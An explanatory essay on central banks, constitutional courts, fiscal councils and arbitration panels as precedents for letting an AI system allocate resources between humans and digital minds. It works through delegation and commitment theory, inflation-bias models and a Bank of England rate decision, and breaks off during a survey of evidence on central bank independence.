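# Central banks, constitutional courts, fiscal councils and arbitration panels as precedents for letting AI allocate resources

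## Four kinds of independent body and the decisions given to them

Democratic societies leave some decisions about who gets what to people whom voters cannot remove. A central bank committee sets the interest rate, which moves income between savers and borrowers. Constitutional judges can rule that a parliament owes a group more than the budget provides. Arbitrators set a police force's pay rise, or the sum a government must pay a foreign investor. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have argued for decades about what gives such people the right to decide, and the same argument may now apply to AI. Some AI systems or other software minds, commonly called digital minds, may turn out to have interests of their own and so a claim to resources. If an AI were to divide resources between them and humans, would that be wholly new, or have societies handed over similar decisions before,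 and on what terms?

The nearest precedents are central banks, constitutional courts, arbitration panels and fiscal councils, which are official watchdogs over government budgets. All are independent bodies, meaning public or international institutions whose members decide or advise without taking instructions from elected politicians or the parties to a dispute. Political scientists more often call them "non-majoritarian institutions". *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) defines these as governmental entities that hold their own grant of specialised public authority, and that voters do not elect and elected officials do not directly manage. The definition fits central banks and courts well, but it fits the other two less well because a fiscal council has hardly any authority and an arbitration panel may consist of three private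 lawyers who disband after the ruling.

### What each body decides

A central bank issues public money and influences how much commercial banks lend. *Central Banks* (van 't Klooster, 2025) reports that at least 78 national constitutions mention the central bank's status. Members of the bank's governing committee are often appointed on its own recommendation, serve long fixed terms and can be removed only for serious misconduct. Their decisions don't need a minister's approval.

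Central banks affect the distribution of wealth, though that isn't their stated purpose. After 2008 several of them turned to quantitative easing, creating money to buy bonds and other assets, which pushed up the prices of those assets. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that the Bank of England's purchases added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of UK households and an average of £350,000 to that of the richest tenth. Rich households already held far more of those assets, so the figures don't show whether the policy widened inequality in proportional terms. Still, the sums are large, and Parliament never voted on how they should be distributed.

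A constitutional court decides whether laws and government acts are compatible with the constitution. Where the constitution contains rights to housing, health care or a minimum income, a person who lacks one of these can bring a claim, and if the court upholds it, the government must find room in the budget to meet it. The claimants and everyone else in their position gain. The losers are harder to identify, because the court usually leaves the government to decide whether to raise a tax or cut another programme. Politicians choose the judges but cannot easily remove them. In Germany, each of the two chambers of parliament elects half the judges of the Federal Constitutional Court by a two-thirds majority, and the judges serve a single twelve-year term. The court's rulings are binding, and a legislature may have to amend the constitution to overturn one.

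Fiscal councils only publish analysis. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, founded in 2010, forecasts the economy and the public finances and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal rules. The chancellor appoints its chair, with the consent of a parliamentary committee. Nobody gains or loses money directly from its reports, which influence policy by making some choices embarrassing or expensive for the government. Ministers can reject a council's analysis, and a legislature can abolish the council.

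That makes the fiscal council a useful yardstick for the other three. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England and probably the most systematic writer on these questions, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise cannot justify giving a body the final say, because experts could publish their advice and leave politicians to decide. A fiscal council works more or less this way, so a body that makes binding decisions needs a justification beyond knowing more than ministers do.

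An arbitration panel settles amounts that the parties dispute, such as a wage increase, compensation for a broken contract or the value of a seized mine. Typically each side names one arbitrator, and those two or an outside institution name a third. One side's gain is the other's loss, although taxpayers ultimately pay if a government loses. The award is binding because the parties agreed beforehand that it would be, and ordinary courts will usually enforce it. Courts set an award aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or a ruling on a matter that nobody had submitted. The parties can change the arbitration clause in their next contract, and a state can leave the treaty under which investors bring their claims.

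| Body | What it decides | Who gains and loses | Does its word bind? | Who appoints it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Interest rates, asset purchases, emergency lending to banks | Savers, borrowers, owners of assets and workers, as a side effect | Yes | Government or parliament, often on the bank's recommendation | The legislature, by changing the law; for the European Central Bank, all member states together |
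| Constitutional court | Whether laws and government acts respect the constitution | Claimants gain; taxpayers or users of other programmes pay | Yes | Usually politicians, often by special majorities | Those who can amend the constitution; later judges |
| Fiscal council | What official forecasts and assessments of the budget contain | Nobody directly | No | Government or parliament | Ministers can disregard it; the legislature can abolish it |
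| Arbitration panel | How to settle the dispute before it | One party gains what the other loses | Yes, by prior agreement | The parties, or an institution they have chosen | Courts, on narrow grounds; the parties, for future disputes |

Each of these bodies is a precedent for only part of the job of allocating resources. Only the arbitration panel has the task of dividing things up, and it divides only what two sides have brought to it. None of the four divides up a society's resources as a whole. Legislatures have kept that work, which they do through taxes and benefits. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* quotes the economist Alan Blinder, who observed that many democracies have independent central banks but "everyone leaves tax policy in the hands of elected officials".

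### Principals, agents and trustees

The standard terms for these relationships come from economics. A principal grants power to an agent and may take it back. For a central bank, the principal is usually a legislature; for a constitutional court, it is the public that made the constitution; and for an arbitration panel, it is the parties to the dispute. The most influential explanation for why a principal would give power away is that it needs to make its promises believable.

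Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe the agent's freedom as a "zone of discretion", which equals the powers the principal has granted minus the instruments the principal keeps for steering the agent or reversing its decisions. Nobody can measure either quantity, so the subtraction is only conceptual, but it shows that two bodies with identical powers on paper can have very different freedom, depending on how easily someone can overrule them. Discretion also creates what the literature calls agency loss, the difference between what the agent does and what the principal would have preferred. Tighter control reduces this loss, but it also reduces the benefits the principal hoped to gain by delegating.

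The scheme assumes a principal with settled wishes, but often there isn't one. A legislature changes at every election. Member states of the European Union disagree about what their common institutions should do. The parties to an arbitration want opposite things, so an arbitrator who followed a principal's wishes would have to pick a side.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone proposed the trustee as a model for cases where the principal has given up power more or less completely. A trustee uses its own judgement for others' benefit and need not follow anyone's current wishes. *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (Majone 2001) makes this fiduciary principle, the duty of someone who holds power on another's behalf, central to how such institutions should work. Thatcher and Stone Sweet point out that a trustee typically governs the very people who delegated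 to it, and give the European Court of Justice as an example. When the Court interprets the founding treaty, its rulings bind the states that wrote the treaty, and those states have little formal control over it. When it interprets an ordinary EU regulation, it is closer to an agent, because the EU's legislators can correct it by passing a new regulation. The same judges can therefore be trustees or agents depending on the case, and Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede that nobody has worked out exactly where the line between the two falls.

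### Legitimacy and acceptance

Legitimacy is the right to decide, while public acceptance is whether people in fact go along with the decisions. The two often occur together, but a population may obey a body that had no right to rule, or defy a court that did. Silence is particularly poor evidence of consent, because inattention looks much the same from the outside. Van 't Klooster remarks, for example, that citizens have "zoned out" of monetary and financial politics.

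Legitimacy matters most when things go wrong. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, notes that voters angry about a failure can vote out the government and keep their faith in the system, but they cannot vote out a central bank's governor, so their anger is liable to settle on the institution itself or on government in general. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, distinguish disliking what a body decides from denying that it should have the power to decide. A finance minister who complains about an interest rate is objecting to a decision. Politicians who wage a sustained public campaign to strip the bank of its powers are challenging its right to decide, and *Reversing delegation?* reserves the word "politicization" for such campaigns.

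An unelected body's right to decide may come from authorisation, procedure or results. Authorisation means that somebody entitled to grant the power did so. Procedure means that the body heard the people affected, followed known rules and explained itself. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, relies on all three sources. Elected politicians create the agency and define its authority, the agency gives reasons that outsiders can attack, and a narrow objective lets the public hold it to account for what it achieves. Arbitrators rely mostly on authorisation, courts on procedure and argument, and central banks on results, at least while inflation stays low. None of these sources can fully replace the others. Someone who seized control of a central bank would still lack authorisation after keeping inflation at 2% for a decade, and a properly appointed committee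 can still reach its decisions arbitrarily.

### The conditions on delegated power

Defenders of independent bodies repeatedly cite the same three conditions. The principal should give the body a mandate, which is a goal or question for it to address. The body's remit, meaning the matters it may act on and the instruments it may use, should be narrow. The principal should also be able to revoke the power by removing members, overriding a decision, rewriting the mandate, abolishing the body or leaving a treaty.

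Revocation is hard to reconcile with insulation, the rules that protect a body from pressure, such as fixed terms, removal only for cause and a separate budget. Majone argues that overriding the body should be neither too easy nor too difficult. If politicians can interfere without consequence, the body isn't independent and its promises add no credibility, but a body they can hardly ever override loses legitimacy. Majone's example of a good balance is German merger control. When the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the firms can appeal to the economics minister. The minister must obtain the opinion of a separate expert commission and can overrule the office only in full public view, which ministers rarely do.

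Some central banks' independence is easier to revoke than others'. The independence of Germany's Bundesbank rested on a 1957 statute that a parliamentary majority could change. The European Central Bank's status rests, with minor exceptions, on a treaty that member states can amend only unanimously, and Majone already thought in 1998 that its designers could have given it a better accountability structure. In Britain, Parliament can readily revoke the central bank's independence. In evidence printed in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Parliamentary scrutiny of regulators* (2022), Tucker recalled an MP's complaint that the Bank of England's officials listened politely to the Treasury Committee and then did as they liked. The reply was that independence was Parliament's to grant, and that members could amend the law if the arrangement was going badly, but until they did,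 interest rates were the Bank's decision.

Tucker's "principles for delegation", which Money and Banking reprints from the 2018 book *Unelected Power*, join these conditions into a single test. They concern agencies that both government and legislature have insulated from day-to-day politics. A society should create one only after wide public debate, and only if:

1. it can specify the goal;
2. its preferences on the matter are reasonably stable and a major social cost is at stake;
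3. government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy;
4. there is good reason to expect the instruments to work, and experts outside the agency can assess them;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or materially shift political power;
6. the legislature can oversee both the agency's conduct and the soundness of the regime;
7. the society can confer the kind of esteem that ties policymakers to their goal.

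Further precepts cover how to build the agency. Legislators should fix its purpose, objectives, powers and boundaries. Decisions should be made by a committee whose members have equal votes and serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill the committee with allies. The agency should publish the principles by which it plans to use its discretion, and enough information for others to monitor it. This differs from Majone's requirement to publish reasons, though people sometimes confuse the two. Operating principles help outsiders predict what a body will do, and published reasons let a critic or a judge test its decisions afterwards. A well-designed body would presumably offer both.

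The fifth criterion has drawn the most criticism. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019) argues that monetary policy already has such large distributive consequences that taking the criterion seriously would mean repealing central bank independence, and that this would be undesirable. Van 't Klooster objects that unelected officials regularly make the kind of political choices the criterion forbids, that some of this is nearly unavoidable, and that how much to allow is itself a question for democratic decision. Tucker concedes part of this, writing that only politics can determine what counts as politics. He keeps the limit because credible promises are hard to make in nearly every area of government, so without a bar on big distributive choices the case for independence would extend to almost everything.

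Much depends on the word "big", which the principles don't define. In practice, people seem to apply the principles by degree. Money and Banking found that the US Federal Reserve had several unranked goals and some newer tools with poorly understood effects on distribution, but still called the case for its independence compelling. A workable reading may be that an agency can affect distribution while pursuing a goal that someone else has set, but can't have distribution as its goal. Tucker's examples of matters to keep under political control are tax and social security. Dividing resources between humans and digital minds looks much more like those than like setting an interest rate. An AI arbiter (an AI system whose ruling on such a division is binding or normally followed) would therefore fail the fifth criterion unless an elected body had first settled the main shares.

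## Why a society gives a decision away

The need for believable promises may be reason enough for a society to give a decision away, even if expertise alone isn't. Some promises are worth making but no longer worth keeping once people have relied on them. People expect such promises to be broken, so they don't believe them. One way to make them believable is to give the decision to somebody with different incentives.

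### The commitment problem

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use the example of a flood plain. Suppose a country would be best off if nobody built houses there, but once houses existed, they would be worth protecting with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but nobody has reason to believe it, because the government would protect a town once it was there. So people build houses, and the country pays for levees that a ban on building would have made unnecessary. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but inventors who expected the government to allow copying would invent less.

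Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one looking ahead but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The policymakers Kydland and Prescott describe face this problem even though they agree on the goal and take the whole future into account. People act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, and by tomorrow those actions are in the past, so the government has no reason to give them any weight. Wiser politicians would face the same problem if they too chose whatever was best at each moment. The background paper for the two economists' Nobel Prize (2004) lists tax rates as well as monetary policy among the decisions with this problem.

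In monetary policy, the temptation is to raise output with a burst of inflation that nobody expected. Alesina and Stella (2010), in *The Politics of Monetary Policy*, give a compact version of the standard model, in which a policymaker tries to minimise the loss

½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation, measured from an ideal rate of zero, and y is output, as a percentage above or below its normal level. The policymaker would like output to be k per cent above normal, perhaps because taxes or powerful unions hold normal output below what the economy could produce. The weight λ is how much the policymaker cares about missing the output goal compared with missing the inflation goal. Output follows the equation

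y = π − πᵉ + ε

where πᵉ is the inflation people expect and ε is a random shock that averages zero, such as a change in the price of oil. Only unexpected inflation raises output. One common reason is that employers and workers agree wages in advance, so an unforeseen rise in prices makes labour cheaper.

People form their expectations, the shock arrives, and only then does the policymaker choose inflation. Since πᵉ is by now fixed, the policymaker puts the second equation into the first and sets the derivative with respect to π to zero:

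π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0, so π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ)

People can work this out too. The shock is zero on average, so their expectation is correct only if πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which simplifies to πᵉ = λk. Actual inflation is then λk − λε/(1 + λ), and output is ε/(1 + λ).

Output therefore averages zero, as it would if the policymaker had kept inflation at zero, but the country also has inflation of λk, known as the inflation bias. If k is 4 and λ is 0.5, the bias is 2 percentage points a year. Had people expected zero inflation, the policymaker would have chosen 1.33%, and output would briefly have been 1.33% above normal. When people expect 2%, the harm from raising inflation further would outweigh the gain in output, so the policymaker keeps it at 2%. Barro and Gordon (2019), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, argue more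 generally that surprises can't occur systematically once people understand what the policymaker wants.

In a companion paper, Barro and Gordon found that fear of losing credibility can hold a policymaker to some rules, but generally not to the ideal one. Alesina and Stella work through a case in which one broken promise brings one period of distrust. With the numbers above, and leaving shocks aside, breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces this year's loss by 1.33 units and adds 2 units to next year's. The promise is therefore believable only if the policymaker gives next year's losses at least two thirds the weight of this year's. A government that expects to lose an election might give them a weight of 0.3, and could then credibly promise inflation no lower than about 0.76%. Reputation also depends on people being able to tell a broken promise from bad luck, which is difficult when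 they can't observe the shocks.

### Rogoff's conservative banker

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. Suppose λ, the weight placed on output relative to inflation, is 0.5 for the public and 0.1 for the banker. The inflation bias falls from 2 points to 0.4, but the banker does less to cushion the economy. The share of a shock that falls on output, 1/(1 + λ), rises from 67% to 91%, so a shock of −3 lowers output by 2.7% instead of the 2% the public would have preferred.

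Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how large the shocks usually are. The table gives the average loss by the public's own standards (with λ at 0.5) when shocks have a standard deviation of 3.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Share of a shock that falls on output | Average loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government decides each year | 2% | 67% | 7.50 |
| Zero inflation whatever happens | 0% | 100% | 6.25 |
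| Conservative banker, λ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 91% | 5.98 |
| Government cushions shocks but somehow resists the temptation | 0% | 67% | 5.50 |

The conservative banker does better than the rigid rule and much better than the government, but not as well as the arrangement in the last row, which nobody can enforce. With the same weights, the government would do better than the banker only if the standard deviation of shocks were above 6.6. A banker can also be too conservative. The best banker in this example has a λ of about 0.14, which fits Rogoff's general result that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

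Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalls that referees objected to the proposal, calling an independent central bank a veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked. In a sense they were right, because the government has replaced a promise to keep inflation low with a promise to leave the banker alone, which it will also be tempted to break. Rogoff answers that independence puts useful barriers in a government's way. This seems reasonable, since a minister who wants to dismiss a governor or change a statute has to do it in public and will probably need other people's votes.

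Those barriers matter most in a crisis. Suppose people expect 0.4% inflation and a shock takes 10% off output. The banker would let inflation rise to about 1.3%, while a government that weighed inflation against output as the public does would choose 4.8%. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992, as Alesina and Stella report, that society does best if overriding the banker is difficult but possible. The banker then acts conservatively in ordinary times and gives way when a shock is large enough to make an override likely. Majone reached much the same view about how hard an override should be, without using a formal model. But nobody can say beforehand exactly what counts as a crisis, and that uncertainty may itself unsettle markets.

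A government might instead hire a banker with ordinary preferences under a contract whose penalty rises in proportion to inflation. This removes the bias, and the banker still cushions shocks as the public would wish. In the example above, the right penalty is 2 units for each point of inflation. A proposal in New Zealand to tie the governor's salary to the inflation target attracted much attention but never took effect. Alesina and Stella doubt that such contracts would work in practice, partly because punishing a central banker during a financial crisis could be politically damaging.

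This argument requires k to be above zero, meaning that the policymaker wants output above its normal level. A policymaker content with normal output would have no reason to create surprise inflation, and Alesina and Stella accept that the debate about independence would then be pointless. But the problem doesn't seem to be an artefact of the simple model. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Rogoff (2023) reports that in a more modern model, welfare is much lower when the central bank can't commit itself than under inflation targeting. Many studies also find lower inflation where central banks are more independent, although economists dispute how much of the difference independence explains.

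The commitment argument may also apply too broadly. A government that promises low taxes on factories will be tempted to raise them once investors have built them. By that argument alone, an independent body should set taxes too, but hardly any country has such an arrangement.

### What officials and politicians work for

In Alesina and Tabellini's model in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), neither politicians nor officials care about the public for its own sake. A politician wants to be re-elected, while a senior official wants a reputation for ability, either to get a later job or out of pride. Performance is the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and luck, and voters and the official's professional peers see only the total.

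The politician only needs to perform as well as voters would expect an average replacement to, and gains nothing by doing better. The official has no such threshold, because every improvement in results raises his peers' estimate of his ability. They know roughly how hard an official in that position will work, so they don't mistake effort for ability, but if he slackened he would look less able than he is.

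Let s be the standard deviation of ability among possible policymakers and n the standard deviation of luck. If office and reputation are equally valuable, the reward for a little more effort is s²/(s² + n²) for the official and about 0.4/√(s² + n²) for the politician. Each works until the burden of further effort equals this reward. Suppose n is 1 and the total burden is half the square of effort, so that effort equals the reward. When abilities differ little (s = 0.5), the official's effort is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36. When they differ a lot (s = 2), the official's effort rises to 0.80 and the politician's falls to 0.18. Wide differences in ability make results a better guide to the official's talent. They also make an election depend more on the politician's ability, and so less on effort.

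Officials are therefore better suited to tasks where ability is uncertain, which Alesina and Tabellini expect to be mostly the difficult ones. This argument doesn't assume that officials are more talented on average. Poor monitoring by itself favours neither side, since more luck in the results weakens the incentives of both politicians and officials. But an official's peers can judge technical work that most voters can't, which is a further reason to leave managing the public debt or regulating utilities to officials. Foreign policy fits the argument less well, because politicians keep control of it even though it is difficult and ability at it probably varies a great deal.

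The second part of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008) adds several criteria that may account for such cases. Politicians are preferable where society's wishes are uncertain and may change, where policies in different areas depend on one another, or where the government needs to compensate people who lose from a policy. Officials are preferable where promises lack credibility, where short-term thinking does damage, or where vested interests have a lot at stake. These criteria conflict when the decision is about who gets what, because the need to compensate losers favors politicians while the stakes for vested interests favor officials.

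### Dividing a cake

The 2007 paper also has a simple model of distribution, in which the policymaker produces a cake and divides it among three voters. Suppose the cake has 9 units. An official instructed to be fair gives each voter 3. A politician, who needs only two votes, gives two voters 4.5 each and the third nothing. An official without instructions may divide the cake in any way, and in the worst case gives it all to one person.

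A voter who chooses among these arrangements before knowing which of the three people she will be has an expected share of 3 under each of them, so if she cares only about the average, she will choose whoever produces the largest cake. But most people would rather have 3 for certain than a one-in-three chance of 9. A common way to represent this is to value a share at its square root, which makes each extra slice worth less than the one before.

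| Who divides the cake | Shares | Expected share | Expected value with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with instructions to be fair | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Politician | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Arbitrary official, worst case | 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.00 |

These figures assume equal effort. A fair official could be much less competent than the politician and still be the better choice, because the voter would accept a cake of 6 from the fair official as readily as a cake of 9 from the politician. An arbitrary division is worse for the voter than the politician's only if it is also extreme. An arbitrary official who gave everything to one person would have to produce a cake of 18 to match the politician. But arbitrary shares of 5, 3 and 1 have an expected value of 1.66, which is still better than the politician's division.

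The politician's effort probably won't be equal, either. In the model, voters expect an incumbent to keep favouring the same people, but they don't know whom a challenger would favour. A voter in the incumbent's coalition gets half the cake now and expects only a third of an average cake from a challenger. If the average cake is 9, the incumbent can produce a cake of 6, give the two supporters 3 each, and keep their votes. Control over distribution therefore protects mediocre incumbents and lets them put in less effort.

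Alesina and Tabellini conclude that delegating the division of resources is worthwhile if society can specify what "fair" means and can trust the official to act on it. They mention India's Finance Commission, which shares revenue among the states by set criteria, as a case that appears to work. But the three voters in their model are identical, so "fair" obviously means equal shares. When people differ in their needs, contributions or legal claims, somebody must first choose among definitions of fairness, and most political argument about distribution is about that choice.

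Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) calls officials who face re-election "politicians" and those who don't "judges", whatever their actual job. Re-election lets the public remove bad officials and discipline the rest, but it also tempts officials to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. Suppose a measure benefits 60 people by 1 unit each and harms 40 others by 2 units each. The total harm is 80 and the total benefit is 60, but a politician who wants to stay in office may still support it. A judge can reject the measure without risking their job, but voters also can't remove a judge who is biased against either group.

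The two models therefore give different reasons for trusting an unelected official. The officials in Alesina and Tabellini's model work hard because other people are judging their ability, while Maskin and Tirole's judges act on their own motives. One such motive is to leave a good legacy, but *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?* (Maskin 2010) notes that this may not always be enough, which is why societies so often make officials run for office. The case for judges is strongest where the majority has an interest in treating a minority badly and there is good reason to think the judges don't share that interest.

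### What politicians choose to delegate

Voters might gain from handing a decision to a fair official, but politicians usually choose what to delegate. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, ask what they would give away. Politicians would keep the power to distribute resources, which wins them supporters, along with any policy that attracts campaign contributions or lets them enrich themselves. They would delegate risky tasks so that somebody else takes the blame for failure. Monetary policy is one such task, and politicians often use central banks as scapegoats. On this view, the fact that politicians delegated a decision is little evidence that the public benefits.

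Politicians may have a further motive for handing decisions to a central bank. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, argue that an inflation-averse central bank helps a mediocre government get re-elected. Voters know roughly what the incumbent's bad policies will do, and they expect the bank to hold down the resulting inflation. They don't know how competent the challenger is. If the challenger turns out badly, a bank that concentrates on inflation will do little to protect employment, so cautious voters stay with the incumbent.

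Data from 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998 fit the argument. When a country's legal mandate for stable prices was one standard deviation stronger, the probability of re-election was 7.5 percentage points higher. Dziuda and Pflueger don't regard this as proof of causation, since the countries differed in many other ways. Their model also allows for politicians who appoint a strict central banker and then pressure that banker before an election. Ronald Reagan publicly supported Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman known for fighting inflation, and reappointed him in 1983. But in 1982, Reagan's team had pressed Volcker at least once not to raise interest rates ahead of the midterm elections.

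### Blinder's tax authority

Alan Blinder worked in the White House and then as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. He had often defended the Fed's independence on the grounds that monetary policy is technical, that its effects are slow, and that the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit. In *Is Government Too Political?* (Blinder, 1997), he admits to a "nasty little thought" that the same reasons apply to much else that governments do, including taxation.

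Blinder proposes three criteria for deciding whether to leave a policy decision to experts. A decision suits experts if it depends more on technical knowledge than on values, and if it requires a long time horizon. The third criterion is whether the effects are general or fall on particular groups. Most decisions involve both technical knowledge and values. Whether a lower tax on capital gains would increase investment is a technical question, but whether more investment would justify a tax cut that favours the wealthy is a question of values. Monetary policy also involves both, because two committee members with identical forecasts may still disagree about how much unemployment is tolerable.

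Blinder sketches an independent federal tax authority "without necessarily advocating" the idea. The president would appoint its members for fixed terms, and they could be removed only for cause. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to encourage things like saving or home ownership, and how to divide the burden between rich and poor. The authority would work out the details and explain its reasoning more fully than the Fed did at the time. Congress could let it decide certain limited matters outright, or have it design a whole tax code, which Congress would then accept or reject in a single vote. Congress could also take back the power it had delegated.

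The single vote had a precedent in military base closures. Congress had been unable to agree on which bases to close because every base had a defender, so it gave the task to a nonpartisan commission and kept only a yes-or-no vote on the complete list. Blinder considers this a success and observes that legislators may be eager to give up power over who should bear the pain. That qualifies the claim that politicians never give up control over distribution, since they may well be glad to lose the power to impose losses while keeping the power to hand out benefits.

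But the third criterion creates what Blinder calls "a genuine dilemma". Interest groups lobby hardest over decisions that create particular winners and losers, which is a reason to give those decisions to people who don't have to win elections. Yet choosing the winners and losers is a value judgement, which is a reason to leave it to elected politicians. The electorate could decide which policies should redistribute income and delegate only the others, but Blinder thinks this "altogether too rational" and expects governments to muddle through case by case. The tax authority is a partial answer, because Congress would choose the distribution and the experts would choose the means. How much that helps depends on how precisely Congress states its choice, because if the instructions were vague, lobbyists would lobby the authority instead.

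Carola Binder (2015), in *Politicians or Technocrats*, notes that the contrast between monetary policy and taxes has become less clear since 1997, because people now pay far more attention to how central banks affect the distribution of wealth. On her reading of the cake model, politicians who notice this will want to take back control of monetary policy. The same model probably strengthens the case for leaving it with the central bank, but only if the bank takes fairness seriously. That conclusion is nearly the opposite of Tucker's rule that an independent agency shouldn't make big choices about distribution. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Tucker worries about officials deciding what counts as fair, and in the cake model someone else has already decided that.

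### What the models assume

The arguments for delegating to an expert assume that the goal is known. In the inflation model, everyone agrees that low inflation and high output are good. The public and the banker differ only in how much weight they give one against the other, and the public knows this difference. In the cake model, society either tells the official what is fair or accepts whatever the official does. Neither model covers cases where the delegate must discover the goal or society still disagrees about it.

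They also assume that people can observe results, if not their causes. Voters and peers see how large the cake is, and the public sees the inflation rate. But Alesina and Tabellini assume that nobody can write performance into an enforceable contract, because public policies usually have several goals and some are hard to measure. If society could write such contracts, it would always do best to hire an official and pay by results. Inflation is one of the easiest policy goals to measure, but it is much harder to check afterwards whether a division of resources was fair, and the people who received the most are unlikely to judge it neutrally.

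Finally, the delegate needs a motive to do the work honestly. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, that motive is only the desire for a reputation for ability. Peers judge the official by the total benefit produced, not by how it is divided, so dividing it unfairly does no harm to the official's reputation. The model therefore explains why the official would work hard, but fairness has to come from clear instructions and the official's willingness to follow them.

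## Central banks and the goal set by law

Legislatures have applied the commitment argument more fully to central banks than to any other kind of body. They have also tried to give central bankers a goal that someone else stated in advance, like the one the fair official had in the cake model. A single decision shows roughly how much that goal determines.

### One interest-rate decision

On 18 December 2025, the Bank of England cut its main interest rate from 4% to 3.75%. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's policies for growth and employment. The Act leaves the definition of stable prices to the Treasury, which must set it at least once a year. Since 2003, chancellors have chosen consumer price inflation of 2%. In *Central bank independence*, a speech at Columbia University, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey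 (2026), calls this arrangement operational independence because the Bank sets neither the objective nor the target.

The Bank then needs a forecast, because interest rates take a long time to affect prices. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, cite research suggesting that prices reach their lowest point about two and a half years after a tightening. A committee that looked only at current inflation would keep acting too late. The Bank publishes a full forecast every quarter. Since a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, its staff have also prepared scenarios. Bailey (2026), in *Remaining anchored*, describes these as a way to explore how a particular shock might spread through the economy.

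The Monetary Policy Committee, made up of five Bank officials and four outsiders, makes the decision. The chancellor appoints the outsiders but has no vote. In December, five members voted for the cut and four for no change. Inflation had just fallen to 3.2%, lower than forecasters had expected but still well above the target. City AM's *Bank of England independence* page called the cut a Christmas present for the chancellor, Rachel Reeves.

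The Bank published its minutes with the decision, including each member's vote and reasons. Whenever inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the committee is doing about it. Members also answer questions from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Bailey (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Committee*, described the previous 15 months of policy as a balance between the risk that domestic price pressures would persist after the earlier shocks and the risk that slow growth and a weakening labour market would pull inflation too low. MPs can't reverse a vote, but they can ask a member why she gave one risk more weight than her colleagues did.

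### Who chooses the number

Economists call this arrangement inflation targeting. The central bank aims for a publicly stated inflation rate, sets policy based on its inflation forecast, and explains any misses. The United States and the euro area now do much the same, but their legislators left more for the central bank to decide.

A 1977 law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, along with moderate long-term interest rates. It doesn't rank these goals or set numerical targets for them. The Fed chose a target of 2% inflation in 2012, decided in 2020 to aim for 2% on average over time, and dropped the averaging in 2025, all without a vote in Congress. It has never set a numerical target for employment. When inflation is too high and jobs are scarce, the two main goals require opposite policies. In December 2025, nine members of the Fed's committee voted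 to cut interest rates by a quarter point, one wanted a larger cut and two wanted none.

The European Union's treaty makes price stability the European Central Bank's primary objective but doesn't define it with a number. The ECB defined it in 1998 as inflation below 2% and changed this in 2003 to "below, but close to" 2%. Since 2021 it has aimed for 2%, considering inflation below the target as undesirable as inflation above it.

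| | United Kingdom | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in law | Price stability first, then support for government policy | Employment and price stability, unranked | Price stability first, then support for EU policies |
| Who chose 2% | The chancellor | The Federal Reserve | The ECB |
| Who votes | Nine committee members | Up to twelve governors and regional bank presidents | Six board members and national governors, who take turns |
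| What the public learns about votes | Every member's vote, on the same day | Every member's vote, on the same day; minutes three weeks later | No individual votes; a summary about four weeks later |
| Who questions the bank | A House of Commons committee | Committees of both houses, at least twice a year | A European Parliament committee, normally four times a year |
| Who can change the legal goal | Parliament | Congress | All member states together |

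In Britain an elected minister sets the inflation target, which is the most openly political choice. In theory this weakens the promise of low inflation, because a chancellor could raise the target to 4% by writing a letter. But the letter would be public, and no chancellor has so far made such a change. Since all three central banks aim at 2%, who sets the target probably matters less for inflation than for whose authority the policy rests on.

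### Whether independence lowers inflation

If the commitment argument is right, countries with independent central banks should, on average, have lower inflation without losing output. Early studies found this pattern. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank, but that growth and unemployment differed little.

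The pattern was less clear in poorer countries. In *Central bank independence*, a survey of the evidence, Bundesbank president Nagel (2026) writes that early researchers found no link between legal independence and inflation in developing countries. They did find a link when they instead counted how often governors lost their jobs, but it is ambiguous because a government may dismiss a governor for letting inflation rise.

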